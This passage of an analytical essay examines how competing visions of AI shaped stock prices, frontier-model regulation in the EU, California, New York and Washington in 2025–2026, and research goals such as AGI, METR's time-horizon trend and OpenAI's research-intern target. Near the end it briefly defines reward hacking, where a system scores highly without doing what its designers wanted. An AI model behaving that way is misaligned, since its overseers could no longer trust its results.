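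The remaining disagreement is about debt. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Krugman argued that AI would reduce total spending only if the people and firms it harmed were so deep in debt that they had to cut their spending by more than the winners increased theirs. He saw no evidence for that, whereas Citrini's scenario depends on mortgages and private loans going bad. Krugman likened the reaction to the fright that a 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion gave Americans who were already anxious about depression and war.

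### Moving a price without making a forecast true

*The week the AI scare turned real* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes a Bank of America economist who likened the sell-off to a bank run started by unfounded rumours. The comparison helps explain the fall in prices, because an investor who expects others to sell American Express has a reason to sell first, even if she thinks the memo is nonsense. But while a run can ruin a bank, a 7% fall in American Express shares does not reduce its number of cardholders or put any of them out of work. The sell-off could fulfil Citrini's prophecy only if it led companies to dismiss workers or lenders to stop lending.

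There were hints of both. Three days after the sell-off, Jack Dorsey, chief executive of the payments company Block, announced that it would cut 40% of its staff, citing AI. Block's shares rose nearly 14% the next day. If shareholders reward companies for replacing people, managers have a reason to do it sooner, and belief in displacement could cause some of it. But a company can hardly plan cuts of that size in four days, so the memo probably doesn't explain Block's decision. Private lenders such as Blue Owl are closer to Merton's bank, since their investors can ask for their money back, but Blue Owl had restricted withdrawals before the memo appeared.

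The S&P 500 recovered from 6,838 at the close on 23 February, the day of the sell-off, to about 7,600 on 4 June, according to Duprey (2026) in *The Stock Market Has Been Here Precisely Once Before*. The forecast in EconoTimes' *Citigroup Sets 8,300 S&P 500 Target for 2027 on Policy Timing* (2026) implies that the index was near 7,400 on 2 December, still about 8% above its 23 February close.

In the memo, shares peak in October 2026 with the S&P 500 near 8,000. Ma reports that the real index also reached its high in early October, though this may be a coincidence. Capital Economics expects the index to end 2027 about 17% below that peak because companies will spend less on AI, whereas in the memo it falls because AI works too well. Even a crash in 2028 would therefore not prove Citrini right unless white-collar unemployment had risen first.

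### Buying AI shares out of fear

Fear of AI can also push some shares up. A person who thinks AI may take her job could buy shares in AI companies, which would gain most if it did. One LessWrong reader of the memo wondered whether data-centre shares might become the only safe asset. Chen turns this motive into a mathematical model of share prices. AI agents wrote most of the model.

In Chen's main example there is a small chance each year of a "singularity", a sudden leap in what AI can produce. Total consumption rises by half, but the typical investor's share of it halves, so her own consumption falls by a quarter. An extra dollar is then worth about three times as much to her as before. Dividends on AI shares more than triple, while dividends on other shares rise by only a fifth. Since AI shares pay best when she most needs the money, she will pay more for them in advance:

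| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it kills everyone | AI shares: price per dollar of dividends | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

Most of the premium depends on her expecting her share of the economy to shrink. If it stayed the same, her consumption would rise by half and an extra dollar would be worth only about a fifth as much to her, so she would pay far less for the same dividends. Fear of extinction also lowers what she would pay, because nobody would be left to collect the dividends (last row). An office worker who worries about losing income to AI therefore has a reason to buy AI shares that a researcher who expects human extinction does not.

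The premium also depends on ordinary savers being unable to buy much of the most valuable AI equity, which founders and early investors hold. If savers could buy it, they could insure themselves properly and the premium would mostly disappear. One possible test of the model is therefore whether the premium shrinks as more laboratories sell shares to the public.

In this model, Chen chose the size and probability of the singularity rather than estimating them from what investors own. The supporting evidence is that the technology-heavy Nasdaq has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but growing profits explain part of that difference. Hope would also raise the price of AI shares, so prices alone cannot show which motive is driving investors.

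Some people may plausibly buy certain shares as insurance against losing their jobs to AI. If they do, those shares should earn less on average, because buyers accept a lower return in exchange for protection. In *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, Shen (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to track news about different AI risks, then examined whether shares that respond to each kind of news earn unusual returns. Shen found no reliable effect for the category that includes job losses. However, that category also covers energy use and environmental damage, which could have blurred the result, and the data end before the sell-offs of February 2026.

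### The four tests for each vision

| Vision | Timing | Channel | Same investment anyway? | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerationist | Before the spending of 2025 and 2026, but after ChatGPT | Strong for venture capital, unclear for the largest companies | Much of it | Spending and capabilities yes, abundance not yet |
| Safety-focused | Warnings came before the boom | Weak, and mostly through news about policy | Probably | Poor, since investment sped up |
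| Open-source | DeepSeek's model came before the sell-off | Investors reacted to a product more than to a vision | Not clear | Cheaper models yes, less spending by large companies no |

The case that a vision moved investment is strongest for accelerationism. Some of the people who formulated it are investors who acted on it themselves. Without it, Amazon and Alphabet would still have built data centres to serve paying customers and keep up with each other, but young laboratories would have found it much harder to raise billions before they had the sales to justify them. As in the example of ten firms, each investor also benefits from knowing that chipmakers, power companies and other investors expect the same future. The vision therefore coordinated investment and probably made it larger and earlier. Whether it was self-fulfilling depends on returns that nobody will know for several years.

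Investors have mostly funded the opposite of what safety advocates want. Warnings about AI's dangers may have helped Anthropic raise money, but the evidence is thin. Shen's results suggest that warnings influence investors less directly. Only one kind of AI-risk news was reliably linked to returns. It was nominally about misinformation, but it peaked with events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act and companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen interprets it as a measure of how clear AI policy is. If that is right, investors respond to danger mainly when governments do. Some philanthropists are an exception and fund safety research because they share the advocates' vision.

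Investors' belief in the open-source vision is the hardest to separate from evidence, because the vision's supporters publish models that investors can test. When DeepSeek showed that a capable model could be cheap to train and free to download, share prices moved more in one day than they have in response to any manifesto. This did not redirect investment for long, and the largest companies went on to spend more than before, partly on chips to run open models.

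## How visions of AI enter regulation

Lawmakers drafting an AI law have to decide which systems to cover and who will check them, and explain why the benefits are worth the trouble. Visions of AI's future can influence all three. They can lead a parliament to write rules for "frontier models" rather than hiring software, and they can determine who counts as an expert. They can also supply assumptions about the consequences of acting or failing to act, which nobody can observe beforehand. In *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy*, Boine treats such narratives as central drivers of AI law. But lawmakers may also be reacting to what AI can already do, or to whoever lobbies hardest.

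### Definitions, experts and costs

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for an AI Act defined AI by a list of techniques, including ordinary statistical methods, and sorted its uses by risk, but had no rules for general-purpose models. Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, traces how that changed. In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added a definition of "foundation models", which became "general-purpose AI models" in the December compromise. The final Act places its heaviest duties for such models on those with "systemic risk", and presumes that risk in any model that took more than 10^25 computing operations to train. Member states had begun discussing general-purpose systems before ChatGPT, but a product with millions of users made them very hard to leave out. The threshold went beyond the evidence of ChatGPT's wide use, because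 it presumes that a model is a danger to society based on the amount of computation used to train it, whatever people use it for.

Interest groups had disputed the draft from the start. In 2023, Onur Bakiner studied 302 responses to it. According to Oldenburg and Papyshev's summary, the groups disagreed with one another and with lawmakers about what AI is and how far law can or should direct it. Lawmakers therefore had several visions to choose from, but a response records only what a group wanted them to believe. To show that it changed the law, researchers would have to find its argument in a later draft. The largest later change concerned a kind of product that was barely on the market when the Commission published its proposal.

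The choice of experts is easier to trace because their names are public. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047, a strict California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Soon afterwards he became chair of a working group on the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document on how companies can meet the Act's duties for general-purpose models. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford was vice chair of another of the Code's groups and co-wrote the report on frontier AI that Newsom commissioned after the veto. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine sets of rules and finds that nearly all call on developers to publish a safety plan, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. It says the rules are similar because the same academics, campaign groups and companies worked on all of them.

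*How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Oleart and Flores Moleón, 2026) describes the same arrangement more critically, arguing that large technology companies help write the rules that bind them. The Code partly supports both accounts. Bengio insisted that companies should not "grade their own homework", and the final text requires outside evaluators. However, a company can do without one if its model is similar to another already considered safe, or if it cannot find anyone qualified.

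The best evidence of how governments describe the consequences of not acting comes from the Chinese, American, French and German AI strategies. Bareis and Katzenbach (2021), in *Talking AI into Being*, found that these documents, nearly all from 2017 to 2020, treated AI as inevitable and warned that countries which fell behind would suffer. The US Defense Department warned that without AI its systems would become "irrelevant to the defense of our people". The German government wrote that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". Bareis and Katzenbach point out that the strategies are inconsistent, because leaders describe AI as unstoppable and then offer to steer it.

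Germany's AI strategy focused on manufacturing and constitutional values, France's on health and clean transport, America's on removing barriers to business, and China's on public services and social control. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that governments start to lock in these visions when they attach money and rules to them. That is plausible, but they analysed what the documents said and did not track spending. Germany had a large manufacturing industry long before it had a vision of AI in factories, and it would probably have subsidised such work almost regardless of how its strategy described AI.

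### Washington in 2026

The Trump administration began with the accelerationist view that regulation is expensive and delay helps China. It revoked President Biden's order on AI safety in January 2025, and its July 2025 plan called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation". Congress dropped a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and threatened some of the states' federal funding. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would override state laws. This is the clearest case of a vision shaping policy because no new AI capability prompted these moves, although many of the companies that would benefit had asked for the same thing. The July plan also recommended that the government test frontier models for national security risks, but CSIS notes that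 few details followed.

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could reportedly find thousands of flaws in major operating systems by itself. Shortly afterwards, the White House began meeting companies about a possible executive order, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The White House had earlier described safety concerns as "hand-wringing", but Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said officials were studying a process under which such models would be released only "after they've been proven safe".

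The draft order would have given the government access to a new model for up to 90 days before the developer shared it with other partners. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May and had invited AI executives to watch, but he called off the signing hours beforehand. BGR Group (2026), a lobbying firm, writes that he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI adviser, raised concerns. Trump said he worried that the order would get in the way of American competitiveness.

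On 2 June the president signed an executive order that *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) calls nearly identical to the leaked draft. The review period was now up to 30 days, down from 90; companies had wanted 14. BGR's Sean Cooksey, formerly counsel to Vice President Vance, still thought that Sacks had "lost the war", because the rest of the order survived and a voluntary system could later become mandatory.

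Lawyers disagreed about how large a step this was. Crowell & Moring called it the most far-reaching federal move into the AI market so far, because Biden's order had required companies to share test results but not the models themselves. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) saw some continuity with the voluntary testing that companies promised Biden in 2023, and considered the order light compared with the EU's binding rules. They also warned that companies that stayed out might find it harder to win government contracts. Companies that depend on those contracts may feel they have little choice but to take part.

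There is good evidence that Mythos's hacking ability prompted the order. The meetings began after the model appeared, and the order covers what the model could do. Officials are to use a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models the order covers, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes the final decision. In its summary, the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) also justifies the order by citing models' ability to find unknown flaws and write working attacks. If the safety-focused vision had been the main cause, the order would probably also cover biological weapons and loss of control.

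But the same ability could have led to compulsory licensing, or only to better defences for federal computers. The accelerationist vision seems to have limited what the government was willing to do. The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing", and its first section attributes American leadership partly to a refusal to stifle innovation with burdensome rules. The order also brought in new experts. Bengio and Bommasani had worked on public documents, but the NSA's test is secret, so outsiders cannot check whether it measures anything useful.

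Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department took the much harsher step of telling Anthropic to stop giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reports that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, even Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, according to the Internet Governance Project (2026).

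The form of this restriction fits the vision of a race with foreign rivals better than it fits the danger. An American criminal could use Mythos to attack a hospital as easily as a foreign one, but the directive did nothing about Americans. But officials who wanted the models withdrawn may have used the law they had, since export controls are among the few powers that let the government block a product overnight. The order could help settle which explanation is right, but the government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes.

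In July attention moved to China and the possible ban on its open-weight models that led to the industry's open letter. Real products again prompted the dispute. Zhipu AI's GLM 5.2 had briefly ranked as the best open-weight model on one independent index before Kimi K3 appeared on 16 July. Performance figures could not settle whether this was a race for security or for customers. People who saw a security race wanted to keep Kimi K3 out, while those who saw a race for customers wanted American open models to compete with it.

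The Internet Governance Project interprets these two months as a conflict between a story about AI safety and a story about an AI race, with the administration wavering "unpredictably and incoherently" between them. The administration did waver, but in a somewhat consistent pattern. Each time, a particular model prompted the reaction, and officials then argued over how much control they could impose without slowing American companies down.

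The federal approach remained mostly voluntary for the rest of the year, and binding rules for frontier models came from the states. Forlini reports that OpenAI worked "very closely with the government" before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in late June, and that by late July officials had almost finished the detailed process for reviewing models. In October, CBS News reported that the Federal Trade Commission had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, using powers it already had. In November, Dario Amodei was still asking Congress to make outside testing compulsory.

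### Open models in California and Brussels

SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of computing. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down, and it also placed duties on the data centres that rented them computing power. Supporters of open models objected that developers would stop publishing their models if they were held responsible for every downloaded copy. Kazeeva reports that Andreessen Horowitz argued the bill would discourage open-source AI and drive start-ups away.

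The objection was stronger against early versions of the bill, before Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote it, accepted amendments that limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. The bill still required developers to take reasonable care that a model would not help cause a catastrophe, which would have been harder for those who released the weights publicly. The extra burden came from a real difference between open and closed models, so whether it was unfair depends on how dangerous one expects the models to be.

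Newsom gave a different reason for his veto. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, also by Wiener, which kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and reserved its main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. An early version would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous. That would have partly met Newsom's concern, but lawmakers removed it. His stated reason therefore explains the veto poorly. The difference was that SB 53 put a lighter burden on developers. It has no shutdown duty and no duties for data centres, and mainly requires developers to publish a safety plan, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers.

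An early version of New York's RAISE Act covered cheap models made by distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. CSIS thinks legislators probably added this provision because of DeepSeek's R1, which had alarmed investors in January 2025. Legislators later removed the provision and adopted California's thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

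The open-source vision entered EU law as an exemption. Article 2(12) of the AI Act excludes AI systems "released under free and open-source licences" unless they are high-risk or fall under the Act's prohibitions or its transparency rules. Negotiators added the exemption late, in the December 2023 compromise. Kazeeva observes that the Act never defines the key term, which may encourage companies to release "openish" systems that withhold important parts. The Open Source Initiative published its definition of open-source AI only in October 2024, after the Act had come into force.

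Recital 102 of the Act, one of the explanatory notes before the articles, shows how the vision entered the law. It says that openly licensed "software and data, including models" can contribute to research and growth. The economic evidence was about ordinary software. A 2021 report for the Commission estimated that open-source software had added €65 to €95 billion to the European economy in 2018. By listing models alongside software, the drafters could apply that evidence to AI models, which had almost no economic record yet.

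In practice the exemption is narrow. A separate clause excuses providers of open models from some paperwork if they publish the weights and certain other information, but it does not apply to models with systemic risk. The most capable open models therefore face the same safety duties as closed ones. The lack of a definition matters mostly for smaller developers, who have to guess whether they qualify.

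### An expectation written as a number

The reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 order was 10^26 training operations, and lawmakers in several states copied it.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Training threshold | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden's order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | 10^26 | None |
| SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 | Training cost above $100 million |
| SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million for the main duties |
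| RAISE Act | In force from January 2027 | 10^26 | Revenue above $500 million |
| EU AI Act | Duties for these models since August 2025 | 10^25 | The Commission can add smaller models |
| Trump's order 14409 | Signed in June 2026 | None | Classified test of hacking ability |

The threshold rests on a forecast that the most dangerous models will be the ones that take the most computation to train. That was reasonable in 2023, when larger training runs had produced most of the recent progress. But on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. In May 2026 CSIS, using estimates by Epoch AI, had counted only three models above that threshold, all older than Mythos Preview: Grok 3, Grok 4 and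 GPT-4.5. Kaplan also wrote that public estimates for Claude had typically been too high.

A fixed threshold can quickly go out of date. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that better methods reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability about sixfold each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations now would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. The two-year figure is below the EU's threshold as well.

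Andreessen Horowitz had complained that falling computing costs would soon bring many ordinary models under SB 1047. More companies can afford 10^26 operations as computing gets cheaper, but improved methods can also let them build dangerous models with fewer operations than that. The revenue condition in SB 53 addresses the first problem by keeping small companies out, but it does nothing about dangerous models that fall below the computing threshold.

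SB 53 may still apply to Anthropic. Under the statute, a company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has trained, or begun to train, a single model above the compute threshold, counting any later fine-tuning. It must then have a safety plan. However, it has to publish a report when it releases a new model only if that model is above the threshold. It could therefore lawfully release a more capable model that falls below the threshold without a report, although the leading companies generally publish such reports anyway.

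Legislators may have kept the 10^26 computing threshold because it gave them a shared number to coordinate around, much as chip planners kept their old rate of improvement in 1994. The threshold helped several states write compatible laws, which is useful even if the forecast behind it was wrong. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year from 2027. The EU can act faster, since the Commission can designate a model below 10^25 if its capabilities or reach are comparable to those of models above that threshold. Trump's order has no computing threshold, probably because it was a response to something a model had already done.

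Before a training run starts, a developer can estimate how much computation it will use, but can test the model's abilities only after some training. A law that applies before training therefore needs a proxy for abilities, such as computation. Kaplan calls computation perhaps the most important resource for AI research, which suggests measuring how much a whole company has available instead of how much was used to train a single model.

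### Lobbying as the rival explanation

Perhaps visions of AI are mostly what companies say while they pursue their interests through lobbying and political donations. Oleart and Flores Moleón report that the technology industry spends more on lobbying in Brussels than any other sector, with Meta, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon and Google among the top spenders. In the United States, Forlini reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $26 million to a political fund that supports Trump. Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz also backed Leading the Future, a fund with more than $100 million that opposes strict AI laws. In November 2025 the fund announced that its first target would be Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group.

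These sums reflect how much the donors cared, but they don't measure what the donors got for the money. Brockman's gift did not stop Trump from signing the June order a few months later. Despite the lobbying in Brussels, the EU passed its Act with a lower threshold than any American state has adopted.

Changes between drafts of a bill are good evidence of how visions of AI enter regulation. The first version of the RAISE Act required outside evaluations, but legislators removed the requirement after fierce opposition. A requirement for outside evaluations was also added to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed before the final text. None of the later state bills that CSIS examined includes the shutdown requirement from SB 1047. CSIS concludes that the strictest bills failed and that those that passed resemble what the leading companies already do. An exception is Illinois's SB 315, signed in July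 2026, which requires independent audits from 2028.

Self-interest only partly predicts companies' positions, as with the open-weights letter. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, as self-interest would predict. But Elon Musk supported it, although the bill would have applied to his company xAI, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, wrote that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic later endorsed SB 53. Its support may still have been self-interested, since rules matching what it already does cost it little and may burden its competitors. But self-interest then explains both support and opposition, and this explanation would need internal documents to back it up.

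Lobbying best explains why particular duties disappeared. It does not explain why Washington took up model testing within weeks of Mythos Preview, since the companies' interests were much the same in March as in May. It also does not explain why the state laws address catastrophes. Having no such laws would have been cheaper for companies, and it was mostly researchers and campaigners with the safety-focused vision who brought the subject to legislators.

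### Whether distant risks crowd out present harms

Oldenburg and Papyshev argue that talk of catastrophe distracts governments from harms people already suffer, a complaint much like Nordmann's about ethics. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) closely read 31 texts by prominent commentators on AI, 13 of them enthusiastic and 10 alarmed. They argue that both camps make claims about the pace of AI that leave less room for democratic decisions.

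The American state laws on frontier models give this criticism some support. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident. A hiring system that unfairly rejects a million applicants one at a time does not meet that definition. The EU's Code is broader and includes large-scale manipulation and risks to fundamental rights.

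To show that warnings of catastrophe crowd out work on present harms, one would need evidence that legislators would have done more about those harms without the warnings. American states have introduced hundreds of AI bills on a wide range of subjects in the past few years, so bills on frontier models have not stopped them from working on others. Laws like SB 53 also require fairly little work from a legislature, since the companies do most of it.

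Europe is a more direct test because the AI Act covers both kinds of risk. In 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or score borrowers, to December 2027 and August 2028. Critics of catastrophe talk want these rules more than any others. The Commission presented the change as a simplification to boost innovation, an argument much closer to the accelerationists' than to the safety camp's. The same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images of real people, with effect from 2 December 2026.

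## How visions of AI set research agendas

Researchers choose problems partly by guessing what funders, employers and colleagues will care about in a few years. A shared vision makes this easier to predict, as the promise of membrane technology did for Dutch chemists. In AI, the umbrella terms that have attracted the most money and people are "AGI" and "AI safety".

### AGI, from book title to company goal

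The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) in a 1997 paper on military technology, but it drew little attention. Around 2002 Shane Legg suggested it to Ben Goertzel, who wanted a book title that would distinguish machines with broad abilities from the narrow programs most researchers were writing. Talk of human-level AI was slightly disreputable then because earlier promises had often failed. Legg co-founded DeepMind in 2010, OpenAI made AGI its stated purpose in its 2018 charter, and in January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta was trying to build it too.

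By then the label "AGI" covered language models, game-playing programs and robots, which had once been fairly separate fields. Writers often trace AGI to the 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College, with some justification, because the organisers hoped to simulate every feature of intelligence.

A company that aims at AGI has a reason to build one large model that does many things instead of ten small ones that each do one thing well. It will work on reasoning, programming and computer use before narrower tasks such as recognising crop diseases. Automating AI research is a high priority, because a system that improves AI would help with everything else. The goal of AGI is only one reason for these priorities, since a general model can also be sold to more customers.

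Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, argue that the field should give up AGI as its guiding aim. The sixteen authors, some of them at Google and Hugging Face, describe six traps that the label makes worse:

- People who use the same word assume that they share a goal, when their definitions differ.
- Vague goals lead to weak experiments. If nobody has said what would count as failure, almost any result can look like progress.
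- Definitions of intelligence look technical but contain value judgements about which abilities matter.
- Incentives or luck can make a goal popular without good reasons. Chasing the top score on a benchmark is one example.
- Researchers who promise a "general" system can put off deciding what it is for and how to test it.
- The aim excludes people who lack enormous computing power, and experts in the fields that AGI would supposedly master.

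They want researchers to pursue many specific goals, divide computing power more evenly among them and give more disciplines and communities a say. They also consider the argument that AGI only needs a better definition, such as a scale of levels like the one for self-driving cars. They accept that this might avoid some of the traps, but think the term is too hyped to be useful.

The results of 2026 are a stronger argument for AGI as a research goal than a better definition would be. General-purpose models have proved unsolved theorems and written difficult software, and a field that had split its computing power among many separate goals might well have taken longer to achieve this. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite the long neglect of deep learning as a case where researchers sidelined a good idea for bad reasons. AGI's defenders can make the same argument about AGI, which was itself sidelined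 in 2002.

However, models have improved most where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, attributes the gains in mathematics and coding to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for successful attempts. This is hard to do when success is ill-defined or takes years to confirm. Some of the progress therefore came from goals specific enough to score, which is close to what Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommended. OpenAI's most closely watched goal is now also narrower than AGI.

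### An intern by September 2026

In a livestream in October 2025, Sam Altman said that OpenAI was on course for an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by 2028. The news report *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* notes that, on the same day, OpenAI completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise capital, so investors were probably part of the intended audience. The dates also seem to have affected OpenAI's research. According to AI Productivity's *OpenAI's September 2026 Deadline for an AI Research Intern*, MIT Technology Review found that the company had refocused its entire research operation around the goal.

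On 6 September 2026 OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached the first target, a "research intern". It defined this as a system that can complete clearly specified research work under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. By mid-August its agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices, and the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since records began in January 2025.

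These figures mostly measure how much researchers used the agents. Success at tasks is a better measure, and it generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what the agents did. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, defined it, took the measurements and graded itself. The objection is fair, although OpenAI also published the unflattering figures.

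OpenAI also warned that research as a whole would probably not speed up as much as these measures. Suppose that agents do 60% of the work on a project ten times as fast, and people do the other 40% at the old speed. A project that took 100 days now takes 46, so research goes about 2.2 times as fast. Even if the agents needed no time, the project would take 40 days.

Anthropic's research may have sped up by a similar amount. Newsroom America reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in November that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. But in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

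If a competitor was automating its research at about the same time, OpenAI would probably have had something like an automated research intern in 2026 even without announcing a date. Announcing the date may still have focused the company's effort and led to the intern a little sooner.

### METR's trend as a yardstick

METR is best known for a chart showing the length of tasks that AI models can complete. It pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, records how long they take, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. In the original study of twelve models released from 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months, according to a review on the blog emptysqua.re.

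| Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (early 2025) | 50 minutes |
| o3 (spring 2025) | Nearly 2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early 2026) | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a work week |

Forecasters use the chart to plan. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) says she based a January prediction on it. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026, but she predicted 24 hours in case progress was speeding up, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Within two months, the prediction felt much too conservative. In November, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cited The Information and put the latest horizon at about a work week and the doubling time at roughly 3.6 months.

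OpenAI's first target does not seem especially bold, since an engineer at any leading laboratory could have reached about the same date by extending the trend. Opus 4.5 came out a month after Altman's announcement, with a horizon of five hours. By September 2026, nine and a half months later, that would grow to about 13 hours if it doubled every seven months, or about 26 hours, slightly more than three eight-hour days, if it doubled every four.

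The date for the full researcher, March 2028, is 16 months after METR's November update. If the horizon starts at 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 870 hours by then, or five months of full-time work. If it doubles every seven months, it will reach only about 195 hours, or five weeks. An error in the starting figure matters less. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, depending on how the analysis treats differences between the people who set the human times. At the faster rate, that would move any forecast date by about four months. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

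A more serious problem is that METR has been running out of tasks hard enough for the best models. METR (2026) reported in January that even its revised set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do. The statistical range for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

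These results matter for the 2028 target, because a fully automated researcher would have to judge which ideas deserve months of work. The trend line is most reliable for tasks with a clear answer, so people who plan by it may be too optimistic about the rest of research. Alternatively, AI may be only a few years behind on tasks that require judgement, as it once was in mathematics.

### Why these dates are weaker than a chip roadmap

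The chip industry's roadmaps worked because suppliers needed a common specification years in advance and could check every two or three years whether they had met it. AI targets share only some of these features.

| | Chip roadmap of 1992 | OpenAI's dates | METR's trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who set it | About 200 people from across the industry | One company | An outside evaluator |
| What it specifies | Feature size, memory capacity and cost | A job that OpenAI defines | Length of task completed half the time |
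| Who can build to it | Every supplier | OpenAI's own teams | Nobody directly |
| Who checks the result | Competitors and customers | OpenAI | METR, while its tasks are hard enough |

Dated goals such as OpenAI's "an automated researcher by March 2028" can coordinate people inside a company much better than they can coordinate an industry. A maker of lithography machines could read the chipmakers' 1992 roadmap and know what to build. A company that sells chips or electricity to OpenAI learns from the 2028 goal only that OpenAI will want a great deal of both. Secrecy adds to the problem, because competing chipmakers wrote their roadmap together, whereas Anthropic said that it redacted METR's report to remove information that could speed up other developers.

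METR's trend gives quicker feedback than the chip roadmap did because new models come out every few months. Its unit of measurement, the time a task would take a person, has also spread, and OpenAI now sorts its own agents' tasks this way. A shared unit lets researchers at different organisations compare results, but each laboratory still has to work out for itself how to reach the next doubling.

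### How AI safety became a field

The term "AI safety" has a history similar to that of "membrane technology". *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016 by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, described some problems that machine-learning researchers already knew, such as how a system copes with data unlike its training data. It also described problems that came from worries about more powerful AI, such as reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing what its designers wanted. Researchers who had studied how systems handle unfamiliar data for years could now present that work as a contribution to safety.

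Funding had begun a year earlier, when Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which divided much of it among 37 research projects. Open Philanthropy, a foundation now called Coefficient Giving, became the largest private funder, and in early 2025 it invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research. Governments joined in 2023, when Britain put £100 million into the team that became its AI Safety Institute. Stephen McAleese, who tracks the field's size, estimated in September 2025 that about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, 600 of them on technical research and 500 on policy and related work, up from 400 in 2022.

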